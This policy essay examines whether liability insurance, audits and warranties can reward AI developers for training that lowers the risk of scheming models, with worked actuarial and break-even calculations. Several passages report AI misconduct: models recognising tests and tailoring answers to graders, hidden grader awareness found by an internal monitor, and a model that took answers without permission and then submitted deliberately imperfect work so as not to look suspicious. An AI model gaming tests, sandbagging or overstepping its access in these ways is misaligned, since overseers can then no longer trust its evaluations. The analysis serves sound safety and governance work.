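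*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model. Even if a model rarely reasons about reward at the start, enough variety in the training makes such reasoning dominant by the end. The rarer it is at first, the more variety this takes.

Kutasov and colleagues, however, found that variety in safety training helped. When they added descriptions of software tools and more varied instructions, the model improved faster on the honeypot tests, although it never needed the tools. This is compatible with the earlier finding, which is about variety in reinforcement learning generally. But an insurer that offered a discount for "varied training" might reward a developer for making its model more likely to pursue graders' approval.

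### Why a discount for good test results could backfire

If insurers cannot tell which training methods work, they might base premiums on how the finished model behaves in tests. Suppose an insurer charges $1 million for each percentage point of misbehaviour in the honeypot tests. A developer that cut its model's rate from 22% to 1% by training it on similar situations would save $21 million. A developer that achieved the same reduction by training its model on ethical advice would save the same amount, even though only the second model also did better in the separate audits. A third developer that limited its reinforcement learning and made its model less eager to please graders would save nothing if the honeypot score did not change.

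Giving the first developer a discount could leave the insurer worse off than giving none. Kutasov and colleagues call training on test-like cases risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general. An insurer would have been misled in a similar way by Google's accident if it had based the premium on how often the model mentioned cheating. The premium would have fallen sharply during a run in which the model probably cheated more.

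Models can also recognise tests. In one example from Højmark and colleagues, GPT-5.5 had to choose between a coding style that users preferred and one that the grader preferred. It treated the contrast as a test and submitted the users' style. In another, a model correctly sided with the users, but did so because it reasoned that graders would reward that choice.

A model may think about graders without revealing it. Højmark and colleagues cite work by Anthropic in which a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. They also describe a Claude Mythos model that obtained the answers to a task without permission, then deliberately submitted imperfect work because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". An insurance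 premium based on test scores would give a developer no reason to look for either behaviour.

The insurer could keep its tests secret and change them every year. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures and protect them against gaming, which would make it harder to train a model for a particular test, but the model could still notice that a situation looked artificial.

Højmark and colleagues' method is more promising. It teaches the model about the grader through further training, so the test doesn't have to mention the grader's preference and the model has less reason to be suspicious. But an auditor would need permission to retrain copies of the developer's model, which is much more access than most testers get now.

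### Contracts for conduct the insurer cannot see

In *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979), Bengt Holmström showed that when someone's effort is hidden, their pay should depend on any signal that adds information about that effort beyond what other signals already show. For example, a shop owner who cannot watch her salesman might compare his sales with those of nearby shops, since low sales are less likely to be his fault if those shops are selling less too.

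For an insurance discount, the idea comes down to simple arithmetic:

smallest discount that works = cost of the training choice ÷ (chance of passing a check with the choice − chance of passing without it)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safer training method costs a developer $30 million. If 95% of developers that use the method pass an audit of their training records, and 20% of those that don't use it also pass, a $40 million discount for passing is enough to offset the cost, because using the method raises the chance of getting the discount by 75 percentage points. If the check is instead a behaviour test that 98% of users and 96% of non-users pass, the difference is only 2 points, and the discount would have to be $1.5 billion. If developers that skip the method are more likely to pass, any discount rewards skipping it.

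An insurer can also leave the developer with part of the loss through a deductible, the amount the developer pays before the insurer pays anything. With a deductible of $500 million, a method that cuts the yearly chance of a disaster from 1% to 0.5% saves the developer $2.5 million a year on average, even if the insurer never learns about the method. A larger deductible would reward safety more, but it would also leave the developer with less insurance, and any part the developer could not pay would not deter it.

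A third tool is a warranty, in which the policyholder promises that something is true and will stay true. A developer might promise that no grader scores its model's reasoning. The insurer can check the promise after a loss and refuse to pay if the developer broke it, so it does not have to inspect every training run.

A policyholder that makes a false statement to its insurer can lose its cover, as *Travelers v. International Control Services* (2022) shows. International Control Services, an Illinois electronics manufacturer, stated in its application for cyber insurance that it used multi-factor authentication. In May 2022, soon after the policy began, criminals attacked the company with ransomware. Travelers investigated and alleged that the company had used multi-factor authentication only for its firewall, not for its servers. It asked a federal court to rescind the policy, which means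 treating it as if it had never existed. The company agreed to the rescission within weeks, before the court had ruled.

The dispute concerned a fact that investigators could establish fairly quickly. A promise about what a grader scored could be checked just as readily if the developer still had the code and logs, so the policy should require the developer to keep them. A promise to "take reasonable steps against scheming" would be much less useful, because the two sides would argue about what the research had shown.

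A developer can also lose cover over an honest mistake. Under Illinois law, an insurer can rescind a policy over a false statement that materially affected its decision to accept the risk, even if the applicant did not mean to deceive. A developer that made Google's mistake and then suffered a loss might therefore have no insurance. This would be a strong reason to check the grader's code before signing an application, but a developer that discovered the mistake later might be tempted to keep quiet. An insurer could reduce that temptation by promising to keep the policy in force if the developer promptly reported the error and fixed it.

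English law is more lenient when a business misinforms its insurer without being deliberate or reckless. Under the Insurance Act 2015, if the insurer would have charged more had it known the truth, it can reduce the claim payment in proportion. For example, if it would have charged twice as much, it can pay half. To apply this rule, an insurer would have to show what it would have charged a developer that trained on its model's reasoning, and no insurer has published such a price.

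Rescission is poorly suited to compulsory catastrophe insurance because it would deny payment to the victims the insurance was meant to protect. A legislature could instead require the insurer to pay the victims and let it recover the money from the developer. That would preserve the threat to the developer only as long as the developer could afford to repay.

### Audits that governments have begun to require

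Illinois has gone furthest among the American states. Its SB 315 requires yearly audits starting in 2028. An audit that checked whether a developer had followed its own safety framework would cover a training practice only if the framework included that practice. Under the law's safe harbour, a federal standard could replace the audit.

The White House has set earlier deadlines. Reuters reported on December 3, 2026, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, by January 31, 2027, and it is still open whether they will cover training. The deadlines come from a voluntary accord the companies signed with President Trump in September.

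Other proposals would have governments license private verifiers. SB 813, a 2025 California bill, would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models. An early version offered developers of certified models some protection against injury suits. Such a scheme would cover training only if the licence required verifiers to examine how models were trained. If they tested only finished models, a developer could reject a safer training method and still be protected.

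It also matters who chooses and pays the verifier. Weil opposes leaving this to developers in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. Brundage and colleagues propose requiring auditors to disclose their financial ties, standardizing contracts so that developers can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and creating a body that can revoke an auditor's accreditation. It might be better for an insurer with a large policy at stake to pay the auditor than for the developer to do so, since the insurer would lose money if the auditor missed something.

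In Europe, the code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers of models that could pose systemic risks to give external evaluators free access for testing, as Fortune (2026) reports. This testing covers the model's behaviour, while the EU's AI Act covers training more directly. The Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document their training methods, their main design choices and the reasons for them, and to give this documentation to the EU's AI Office on request. Insurers have no right to see it, but they could ask for a copy as a condition of cover, and a developer that sells its models in Europe could not easily claim to have no such documentation.

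## Whether a failure with no loss record can be priced

Even an insurer that knew exactly how a developer had trained its model would still have to decide what premium to charge. Insurers normally set premiums by studying past losses, but no scheming model has yet caused a catastrophe, so they have no such losses to study.

### How an actuary sets a premium

An actuary, the specialist who calculates premiums, starts with the expected loss, which is the chance of a claim multiplied by its average size. He then adds other charges:

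premium = expected loss + uncertainty charge + cost of capital + expenses

The uncertainty charge protects the insurer in case its estimate of the loss is too low. The cost of capital is the return investors want on the money the insurer must hold for a bad year. Expenses include staff, brokers' commissions and inspections.

In most kinds of insurance, the expected loss is a large part of the premium; Trout writes that insurers typically aim to pay out 40% to 60% of their premiums in claims. For a rare catastrophe, the other charges can be far larger than the expected loss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an insurer sells a developer $2 billion of cover and estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of having to pay all of it. The expected loss is only $2 million a year. But the insurer must keep about $2 billion available, and if its investors want 4% a year for putting that money at risk,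 the capital costs $80 million a year. If the developer halved its risk, the expected loss would fall by $1 million, but the insurer would still need the same capital.

This helps explain why insurers told Trout they would want an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the coverage limit, when a typical cyber policy costs 0.05% to 0.5%. If the premium covered only expected losses, the insurers would expect a full payout every 10 to 17 years. More likely, most of it would cover the cost of capital and compensate them for their uncertainty about the risk.

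With a $2 billion policy limit, the insurer pays the same amount whether a disaster costs $50 billion or $10 trillion. This makes pricing easier, because the actuary mainly needs to know how likely a disaster of at least $2 billion is.

### What an empty loss record shows

A record with no losses still contains some information. If the chance of a catastrophe is p in each developer-year (one frontier developer operating for one year), the chance of seeing none in n developer-years is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. Statisticians usually treat a rate as ruled out if it would have produced such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that survives this test is roughly

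p = 3 ÷ n

Five developers accumulate 20 developer-years in four years. If none of them causes a catastrophe in that time, the formula puts the upper limit on each developer's annual risk at 15%, and the exact calculation gives 14%. This rules out only the most pessimistic estimates. Ruling out annual rates above 1 in 1,000 would take 3,000 developer-years without a catastrophe, or 600 years for five developers.

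Showing that a training choice helps is much harder still. Suppose the yearly risk is 1 in 1,000 without the choice and 1 in 2,000 with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference from losses alone, by the usual statistical standard, an insurer would need about 47,000 developer-years in each group. It would expect about 47 catastrophes without the choice and 24 with it. Five developers would need nearly 19,000 years to produce this much data, and they would presumably change their methods after the first few catastrophes.

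These calculations also assume that the risk is the same every year, which is far too optimistic. Trout and colleagues report that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete alone doubles about every four months, while claims data can take a year or more to influence prices. At that rate, task length grows eightfold in one year. Econofact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI’s Growing Risks?* (2026) also predicts that historical data will be a weak basis for modelling the most important future risks.

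An insurer might try to get more data by counting customers instead of developers, but customers using the same model are all running copies of the same weights, so their records are not independent. If 10,000 hospitals use a model for a year without trouble, but the model would cause harm only when given an opportunity that has not yet come, the insurer learns little more from those 10,000 years of use than it would from one.

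Smaller accidents are a more promising basis for pricing. Trout and colleagues want insurers to pool data on incidents and near misses, which would obviously include the Hugging Face break-in. Such a database could show how often models bypass restrictions. But to estimate the chance of a catastrophe from that, an actuary would need to know how closely bypasses and catastrophes are related, which Weil's juries would also have to estimate.

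### When a clean record is misleading

Car insurers offer discounts to drivers who haven't made a claim for several years. This works because careless drivers have more small accidents, so a clean record is good evidence of care. An insurer can infer little from the clean record of an AI model that may be behaving well because someone is watching.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an insurer thinks 5% of frontier models are scheming. It has a test that 99% of the other models pass, but 90% of scheming models also pass because they recognise the test. Out of 1,000 models, about 45 of the 50 scheming models and 940 of the 950 others would pass. So about 4.6% of the models that pass (45 out of 985) are scheming.

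Passing the test lowers the insurer's estimate by less than a tenth, and a premium proportional to the risk would fall by the same fraction. Failing is much more informative, which makes the test worth running. About 5 scheming models and 9 or 10 others fail, so a model that fails has about a 34% chance of being a scheming one.

Repeating the test helps only if each attempt is a new chance to catch a scheming model. If it is, ten passes in a row lower the estimate to about 2%. But if the same 90% of scheming models recognise the test every time, they pass all ten, and the estimate stays at about 5%. The insurer would need to know which case applies to decide how much ten passes should lower its estimate.

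### The insurance industry's own test

In 1982 Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, published criteria for deciding whether private insurers can cover a risk. The Geneva Association (2025) applied nine of them to generative AI. Its assessment covers ordinary business risks, such as false statements and copyright infringement, so the table's last column applies the same criteria to a catastrophe caused by scheming.

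| Criterion | What an insurer wants | Generative AI, according to the Geneva Association | Catastrophe caused by scheming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses that happen by chance | Hard to judge without systematic validation | The model may choose its moment |
| Maximum possible loss | A worst case the insurer can afford | Failures could spread across industries | No obvious ceiling |
| Average loss | A moderate typical loss | Potentially high | Very large |
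| Loss frequency | Enough similar losses to estimate a rate | Little data now, but probably enough in the medium term | No losses so far |
| Information asymmetry | Customers who know little more than the insurer | Insurers struggle to verify customers' safeguards | The developer knows how it trained the model, but perhaps not whether it is scheming |
| Adequate premiums | A price that covers costs and that customers can afford | Uncertainty may price out small businesses | Large developers could probably pay |
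| Acceptable limits | Enough cover to be useful | Insurers hesitate to offer high limits | Tiny compared with the possible loss |
| Public policy | Cover that society accepts | Ethical concerns about harmful or biased content | Few obvious objections to compensating victims |
| Legality | Clear and lawful terms | The law is still changing | Unclear who would be liable, and for what |

*Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025), the association's official summary, lists maximum possible loss, average loss and information asymmetry as the most serious problems. One part of the CSIS report gives the same three, but another lists loss frequency instead of average loss. The association admits that its ratings are subjective and offers them as a basis for discussion.

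Losses so far vary so widely that their average is an unreliable basis for pricing. CSIS lists an invented refund policy that cost Air Canada 812 Canadian dollars, a deepfake that cost the engineering firm Arup $25 million, and Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. A few more losses as large as the settlement would raise the average sharply.

The biggest difference between scheming and the risks the association had in mind is how often they cause losses. False statements and biased decisions will probably cause businesses many losses over the next few years, and insurers will learn from them. If catastrophes became frequent enough for insurers to estimate their rate from claims, insurance would have failed to help prevent them.

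Information asymmetry may be a slightly smaller problem for scheming than for ordinary AI risks. Adverse selection requires customers who know they are unusually risky. In the association's survey of 600 businesses, those that had suffered severe AI failures were the most interested in cover, which is the pattern insurers fear. A developer deceived by its own model doesn't know that it is a bad risk, though it does know which safety measures it skipped, and that may be enough to make it more eager to buy cover.

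### One fault and thousands of claims

Leung and colleagues use a shorter version of Berliner's list that makes independence a separate criterion. Losses are independent if one customer's accident doesn't make another's more likely. Most warehouse fires are roughly independent, but some spread to neighbouring buildings.

Suppose that 1,000 businesses each have a 1% chance per year of losing $10 million because of an AI agent. An insurer that covers them all expects ten losses a year, costing $100 million. If the losses are independent, there will be more than 20 in fewer than one year in 500, so $200 million is enough to pay the claims in almost any year. Now suppose that all the businesses use the same model, and that the risk is a fault in it that would hit them all at once. The expected cost is still $100 million a year, but the insurer owes nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion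 in the other. It therefore needs 50 times as much capital to be sure of paying.

If capital again costs 4% a year, each business pays $100,000 for expected losses, plus $8,000 for capital if the losses are independent or $400,000 if they are correlated. A training method that halved the risk would take $50,000 off the expected losses either way, which is nearly half of the $108,000 premium but only a tenth of the $500,000 one. Correlation therefore raises the premium and reduces the share of it that safer training would save.

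The real market is closer to the second case, since Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) concludes that private insurers can pool ordinary agent failures if claims are limited and investigators can trace the failures. But a bad model update would hit all of a provider's customers at once, so the paper proposes a separate public or pooled fund for such shocks.

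Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude, at least for now, losses caused by failures at the company that supplied the model. This is sensible because it helps insurers stay solvent. But deployers' policies would then not cover the kind of failure that safer training is meant to prevent, so the deployers' insurers would have no reason to favour a better-trained model.

Such an exclusion would also be hard to apply. The insurer would have to show that the fault lay in the model and not in the software the customer had built around it. Trout and colleagues suggest running the same prompts on the bare model to see whether the mistake recurs. That could work well for a false statement, but a scheming model might behave perfectly in the rerun because it no longer had access to the hospital's equipment, or because it detected the investigation.

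### How much insurers could pay

American property and casualty insurers together hold more than $1 trillion in surplus, meaning assets beyond what they expect to owe. Only part of that is available for any one disaster. The same money backs policies on the country's homes, cars and factories, and it belongs to many separate companies, none of which will risk most of its share on a single event. Regulators also step in when an insurer's capital falls too low, and can take control of the company.

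Trout and colleagues think private insurers could absorb, with difficulty, a catastrophe costing in the low tens of billions of dollars. Insured losses from the September 11 attacks were about that size, at $32.5 billion out of roughly $80 billion in total damage. Trout and colleagues consider larger catastrophes all but uninsurable without governments.

Trout expects the supply of cover for one developer to run out at about $500 million. The industry has far more money than that, so the immediate limit is how much insurers are willing to risk. Trout and colleagues believe businesses using AI agents could have cover in the billions by 2030 if insurers cooperate on data, standards and modelling.

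Insurers could hold too little capital for losses from AI scheming because of how they measure large losses. Trout describes a common measure called the probable maximum loss, which is the loss an insurer expects to exceed only once in, say, 100 or 250 years. A catastrophe with a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year is rarer than either threshold, so the measure would miss it. An insurer that relied on this measure alone could sell billions of dollars of cover, report no serious exposure, and charge almost nothing for the capital it would need.

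### Rare events that insurers do price

Insurers have never had complete loss records for the worst disasters. When they have little claims data, they try to model the causes instead. For hurricanes, they simulate thousands of possible storms and estimate the damage each would do to the buildings they insure. Trout accepts that such modelling is speculative when there is little data to check it against, but argues that it can work. He examined four kinds of catastrophe to find out how well it works.

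Nuclear power is his best example. A 1981 study worked backwards from premiums and found that insurers expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in every 400 reactor-years. The latest government-commissioned report had estimated once in 20,000. In 1992 a study of actual accidents found that the insurers' estimate had been closer, even though they had no long record of meltdowns to learn from. Premiums also include charges for capital and uncertainty, however, so some of the insurers' apparent foresight may have been ordinary caution.

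Insurers have a mixed record on pandemics. Life insurers use past epidemics to model how many extra deaths a new one might cause, and regulators in some countries make them hold capital against that risk. They came through COVID-19 fairly well, but insurers that covered businesses for lost income did not, because they had failed to foresee long lockdowns. Many thought their policies excluded pandemics, and courts ruled against some of them.

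Cyber insurers also did better than their reputation, at least in total. In 2017 the WannaCry attack cost insurers about $60 million and NotPetya cost them about $3 billion, yet American cyber insurers paid out only 32.4% of their premiums in claims that year. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world and cost insurers between $400 million and $1.5 billion. Early reports found no large rise in premiums afterwards, which is encouraging because a single fault had hit many customers at once.

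Terrorism is the clearest case of insurers failing to price a risk. Before September 2001, they usually included it in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge, and American insurers kept doing so even after attacks that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. After the September 11 attacks, insurers excluded terrorism or raised prices steeply. At Chicago's O'Hare Airport, the price of each dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold.

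Trout concludes that insurers price a risk tolerably well when they know they are exposed to it, even if they are very unsure of the odds, but do ruinously badly when they haven't thought of the risk. He adds that governments and markets didn't foresee the September 11 attacks or the Covid lockdowns either.

This conclusion warrants caution. Nuclear and cyber insurers have stayed profitable partly by limiting or excluding the worst losses, so their records are weak evidence of whether they could price those losses. It is also easy to decide after a disaster that nobody had thought of it. Schwarcz and Wolff, for example, treat the surge in ransomware claims as evidence against cyber insurers, while Trout attributes the heavy losses of 2020 and 2021 to the pandemic and so does not count them against insurers.

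### Which kind of risk scheming is

Scheming is a known risk. Researchers test for it, California requires developers to report one form of it, and Anthropic has warned investors about catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Trout and colleagues list "scheming" among the ways AI agents fail. By Trout's rule, insurers should therefore be able to price it tolerably well.

Insurers knew about terrorism in 2001 and about pandemics in 2020, but they missed how large the disaster could be and which of their policies it would reach. An insurer can likewise know that some models may scheme without realising that its general liability policies would have to pay if such a model disabled a chain of hospitals. The amount of silent cover in older policies suggests that many insurers are in this position, as they were with terrorism before the 2001 attacks.

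The new exclusions will reduce this exposure, but an insurer that excludes scheming has no need to price it. Trout's narrow mandate would forbid such exclusions for the catastrophes it named, so the insurer would at least know that it was exposed to them. He suggests that the mandate could also require the insurer to search systematically for new threats, so that fewer came as a surprise.

Nuclear engineers estimate the chance of a meltdown from the failure rates of individual parts. A model's weights have no comparable parts, so an estimate of AI risk would lack such rates. Unlike a hurricane, a scheming model might also adapt to whatever the insurer checks, as terrorists and hackers do. That makes terrorism a more worrying comparison than hurricanes. Trout reports that even after years of work, underwriters have little confidence in their terrorism risk models and use them because they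 are better than nothing.

### Attempts to estimate the risk

Researchers have begun to apply nuclear engineers' methods to AI. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) maps the steps that could lead to several kinds of catastrophe, including a sudden loss of control, and compares each catastrophe with a historical precedent. An actuary could use such a map to estimate the probability of a catastrophe by giving each step a probability and multiplying the probabilities.

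For the hospital case, the steps and their invented probabilities might be:

- A training run produces a scheming model (5%).
- The model passes the developer's tests (90%).
- It gains access to critical systems (10%).
- It acts before anyone stops it (20%).
- The damage reaches $2 billion (10%).

Multiplying these numbers gives a chance of about 1 in 11,000, but nobody knows any of them well. If the 90% stays fixed and each of the others could be half or twice as large, the chance could be anywhere from about 1 in 700 to 1 in 180,000. The list of steps could be wrong too. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) notes that experts dispute both the structure of such scenarios and the values in them. Most existing work describes several scenarios in words without giving them probabilities, which makes it hard to use for choosing between precautions.

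Without loss data, the probabilities have to come from experts. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends starting with an expert's estimate and revising it as new test results arrive. The calculation that lowered 5% to 4.6% was a small example. The method is sound, but when each result is weak evidence, the revised estimate stays close to the expert's original one. The paper also warns that the assumed chain of causes is hard to validate.

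*Dark Speculation* (2025) borrows a simple model from insurance, in which disasters arrive at random and each causes a loss of random size. An actuary needs only the average rate of disasters and the range of losses to work out what an insurer might owe over ten years. The rate is constant in this version, but the rate of AI disasters could rise as models become more capable or fall as developers learn to train them better.

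Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, are another possible source. Trout thinks they might help a government set premiums but need considerable work first. They are hard to use for very rare events because few people will bother to correct a price that is too high. Suppose a contract pays $1 if an AI catastrophe happens this year and trades at 1 cent, while the actual chance is a tenth of that. Someone who bets against the catastrophe has to tie up 99 cents for a year to make 1 cent, which is less than a savings account often pays. People who bet on a true catastrophe may also doubt that anyone would be around to pay them.

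Published estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction vary widely. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reported in September that an Anthropic researcher had put it at more than 10%. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter said this estimate covered the next decade. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert estimated a 3% chance by 2100, while the median superforecaster, someone with an exceptional record of predicting events, estimated 0.38%.

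Spread evenly over the years, these come to roughly 1 in 100, 1 in 2,600 and 1 in 20,000 a year. On $2 billion of cover, the expected annual loss would be $20 million, about $770,000 or about $100,000. But these are estimates of extinction, after which nobody could claim on a policy. An insurer needs the probability of a severe disaster that leaves surviving victims and working courts and banks. That probability is presumably higher, and AI catastrophes of that kind need not involve scheming. But if well-informed people differ by a factor of 200 about extinction, an insurer has little reason to trust any single estimate of a smaller disaster.

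### The price of a difference

If an insurer charges every frontier developer 8% of the policy limit and that is enough on average, it makes money without knowing which developers are safest. Trout's cases mostly show that insurers can profit without this knowledge. He acknowledges that cyber insurers' good overall results are little evidence of how accurately they price individual customers. Nuclear insurers, which inspect plants, are the exception.

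To reward a training choice, an insurer has to price the difference it makes, which is in one respect easier than pricing the whole risk. In the five steps above, a method that halves the chance of producing a scheming model also halves the chance of the disaster, whatever the other four numbers are. An insurer could therefore offer a percentage discount without knowing the total risk, as long as it had good evidence of the halving and the method didn't also make a scheming model better at passing tests. At present, that evidence would have to come from experiments on behaviour that falls far short of a catastrophe.

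The insurer would also have to decide which part of the premium to apply the discount to. At a rate of 8%, $2 billion of cover costs $160 million a year. Suppose $2 million of that covers the expected loss, $80 million covers the cost of capital, and $78 million covers uncertainty and expenses. Halving the risk would save the developer $1 million if the discount applies only to the expected loss, or $80 million if the whole premium falls in proportion to the risk. Both approaches are defensible, but an insurer that still needs the same capital has good reason to offer a saving much closer to $1 million.

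An insurer could not tell from its claims whether it was giving discounts for the right training methods. A car insurer that gives a discount for a useless gadget soon notices that drivers who have it crash as often as everyone else. But catastrophic AI failures are so rare that an insurer could discount a useless training method for centuries before its losses revealed the mistake. An insurer that refused a discount for a method that worked would not discover its mistake from its losses either.

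The uncertainty charge may be easier to reduce than the expected loss. It depends on how much the insurer knows, so a developer could lower it by sharing training records, paying for independent experiments or letting the insurer's staff study its models. Cutting the charge by only $10 million would save the developer ten times as much as halving the expected loss. A developer that shared its records could therefore pay less for insurance than a rival that trained its models more safely but did not share its records.

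## Whether the saving can outweigh the lost capability

Even if an insurer could see how a developer trained its model and knew how much each training choice lowered the risk, the developer would still have to decide whether a safer choice was worth its cost. That depends mainly on how much of a disaster's cost the developer could ever pay and how much business it would lose by selling a weaker model.

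### The break-even condition

A developer that cares only about money comes out ahead if

(fall in the chance of disaster × chance that a court holds it liable × smaller of the harm and its assets) + premium saving > capability cost

The condition uses the smaller of the harm and the assets because a company cannot pay out more than it has.

Suppose a developer has revenue of $50 billion a year. Anthropic will take in about that much in 2026 if its fourth quarter matches its third, judging by figures in Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026) and Williams's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026). A safer training method would cost the developer 1% of its revenue, or $500 million a year, and lower the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster from 0.2% to 0.1%. After a disaster, the victims would win in court half the time and could collect up to $100 billion from the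 developer's assets.

Society avoids expected harm of 0.1% × $1 trillion, or $1 billion a year, which is twice what the method costs. The developer avoids only 0.1% × 50% × $100 billion, or $50 million. Suppose it also has $500 million of catastrophe cover, and the method lowers its rate from 14% to 10%, the top and bottom of the range that Reti and Weil estimate for catastrophe bonds. That saves another $20 million. The developer would give up $500 million to save $70 million, so it would reject a method that society should want.

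Even the $20 million discount is an optimistic assumption. The method lowers the expected payout on $500 million of cover by only $250,000 a year, one-eightieth of the discount. The rest would have to come from lower charges for uncertainty and capital.

### Which numbers change the answer

The table changes the example in one or two respects at a time.

| Change to the example | Developer saves per year | Method costs per year | Does it pay? |
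|---|---|---|---|
| None | $70 million | $500 million | No |
| A court is certain to hold the developer liable | $120 million | $500 million | No |
| Victims can reach $200 billion of assets | $120 million | $500 million | No |
| Certain liability and $200 billion of assets | $220 million | $500 million | No |
| The disaster costs $10 trillion | $70 million | $500 million | No |
| The chance of disaster falls from 2% to 1% | $520 million | $500 million | Just |
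| The developer has $20 billion of cover at the same discount | $850 million | $500 million | Yes |
| The method costs 0.1% of revenue | $70 million | $50 million | Yes |

Strict liability increases the saving, but not enough on its own to outweigh the lost capability, because it can only raise the developer's chance of paying from 50% to 100%. Once the damages exceed what the developer owns, a larger disaster doesn't increase its loss. More insurance cover would work if insurers sold it, but the insurer would be giving up $800 million in premiums to avoid $10 million in expected claims.

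Whether the method saves the developer money depends heavily on the capability cost. The developer breaks even when that cost is $70 million, or 0.14% of revenue, so a method that costs less than this pays off even if nothing else in the example improves.

### What safer training costs

Training a model on the reasons for good behaviour is probably cheap enough, since the dataset Kutasov and colleagues used was so small that training on it must cost far less than $70 million. If the training leaves the model just as good at its work, the developer should use it, but might do so even without liability or insurance because customers also prefer a model that behaves well. Liability and insurance change the developer's choice only when a method's net cost is between zero and $70 million, about half a day's revenue.

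Monitoring gives a sense of how much more a developer may be willing to spend. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* listed expanded monitoring of models' written reasoning among the company's new safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the cost of the new monitoring at about 20% in extra computing power. If Anthropic had paid 20% more for all its computing in the second quarter of 2026, when it spent $5.6 billion, the extra cost would have been $1.1 billion in three months. (OpenAI presumably monitors only part of its computing.)

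This is the cost of monitoring a model rather than training it differently, and monitoring does not make the model less capable. But the cost does affect one training choice, because a developer that spends so much on reading its models' reasoning has its own reason to avoid training that makes the reasoning misleading.

The cost of limiting reinforcement learning is harder to express in dollars. Even if a developer knew how many points its model would lose on a benchmark, it would still have to predict how many customers would leave. Anthropic's recent results suggest that customers may react quickly. Its revenue grew by about 147% in the second quarter of 2026 but by only 45% in the third. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, partly blames a period when its models compared poorly with competitors', although he also mentions customers' concerns about data retention and a possible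 seasonal dip. Each percentage point of growth lost that quarter cost Anthropic $116 million in revenue, more than the developer in the example saves in a year.

Delay can be just as expensive. If a company's revenue is growing 45% a quarter, falling one week behind loses it about 3% of its revenue, or roughly $470 million in a quarter like Anthropic's third. This estimate is too pessimistic because it assumes the delay holds back all growth, while customers can keep using the older models. Still, a short delay could use up the example's $500 million.

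When a company sells less, some of its expenses normally fall too. Anthropic would save less than most, because it has signed computing contracts worth $630 billion and, according to Tully, cannot cancel 70% of them. Its adjusted operating margin was 10% in the first half of the year. At that margin, losing 1% of revenue without cutting any costs would reduce operating profit by a tenth.

### The judgment-proof problem

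The developer in the example is judgment-proof against most of a $1 trillion disaster. Victims could recover at most $100 billion, so the developer leaves the other $900 billion out of its calculation.

The next table keeps the example's probabilities and varies the size of the disaster.

| Cost of the disaster | Expected harm avoided per year | Expected damages avoided per year |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion, about the cost of NotPetya | $10 million | $5 million |
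| $100 billion | $100 million | $50 million |
| $1 trillion | $1 billion | $50 million |
| $16 trillion, about what the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States | $16 billion | $50 million |
| Human extinction, with no court to sue in | Beyond any sum | Nothing |

The developer can pay for a disaster of up to $100 billion, so strict liability would make it take all the harm from such a disaster into account. But at these probabilities, preventing one is worth less than $500 million a year, both to the developer and to society. The method is worth its cost only against disasters of more than $500 billion, and the developer's assets would cover at most a fifth of that harm.

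Liability works much better against disasters that are smaller and more likely. Suppose a disaster would cost $50 billion, which the developer could pay in full. If the method cut the yearly risk of that disaster by one percentage point, it would be worth $500 million to society. A real method might also reduce the risk of several kinds of disaster at once, and the developer would then add up the savings.

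No court could award damages after human extinction, so liability gives developers no extra incentive to prevent it beyond their own wish to stay alive. (Weil's punitive damages would make developers pay for the risk of extinction when a smaller accident occurs.) Trout argues that preventing catastrophes people survive should also reduce the risk of extinction, to the extent that the two risks are correlated. That seems plausible for scheming, since the same hidden aim could lead to either. Developers would still be rewarded financially only for preventing the disasters that people survive.

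Limited assets can also make a company spend more on safety, because some of that money would otherwise have gone to victims. If a disaster would bankrupt a developer anyway, having spent $500 million on a safer method leaves its owners no worse off when one happens. The economist Steven Shavell points out that this effect is small for rare accidents. With a 0.2% chance of disaster, it lowers the method's expected cost by at most $1 million.

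Governments can require companies either to buy insurance or to hold a minimum amount of assets. According to Trout, research findings conflict on which works better. Minimum assets may work better when a company mainly controls how likely an accident is, and insurance when it mainly controls how bad the accident will be. Training choices mostly affect the likelihood, which favours minimum assets. But Trout doubts that Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash.

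### Whether developers could pay $20 billion

In 2025 Trout tested whether the main developers were judgment-proof by asking if each could survive an unexpected liability of $20 billion. He chose that figure because it seemed to be the most insurance any company could buy.

Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon passed easily. Smaller companies such as Mistral and Cohere probably failed. Anthropic, then worth about $60 billion, probably failed too, unless its investors would put in more money. Trout was unsure about OpenAI, which had a $300 billion valuation but was losing billions of dollars a year.

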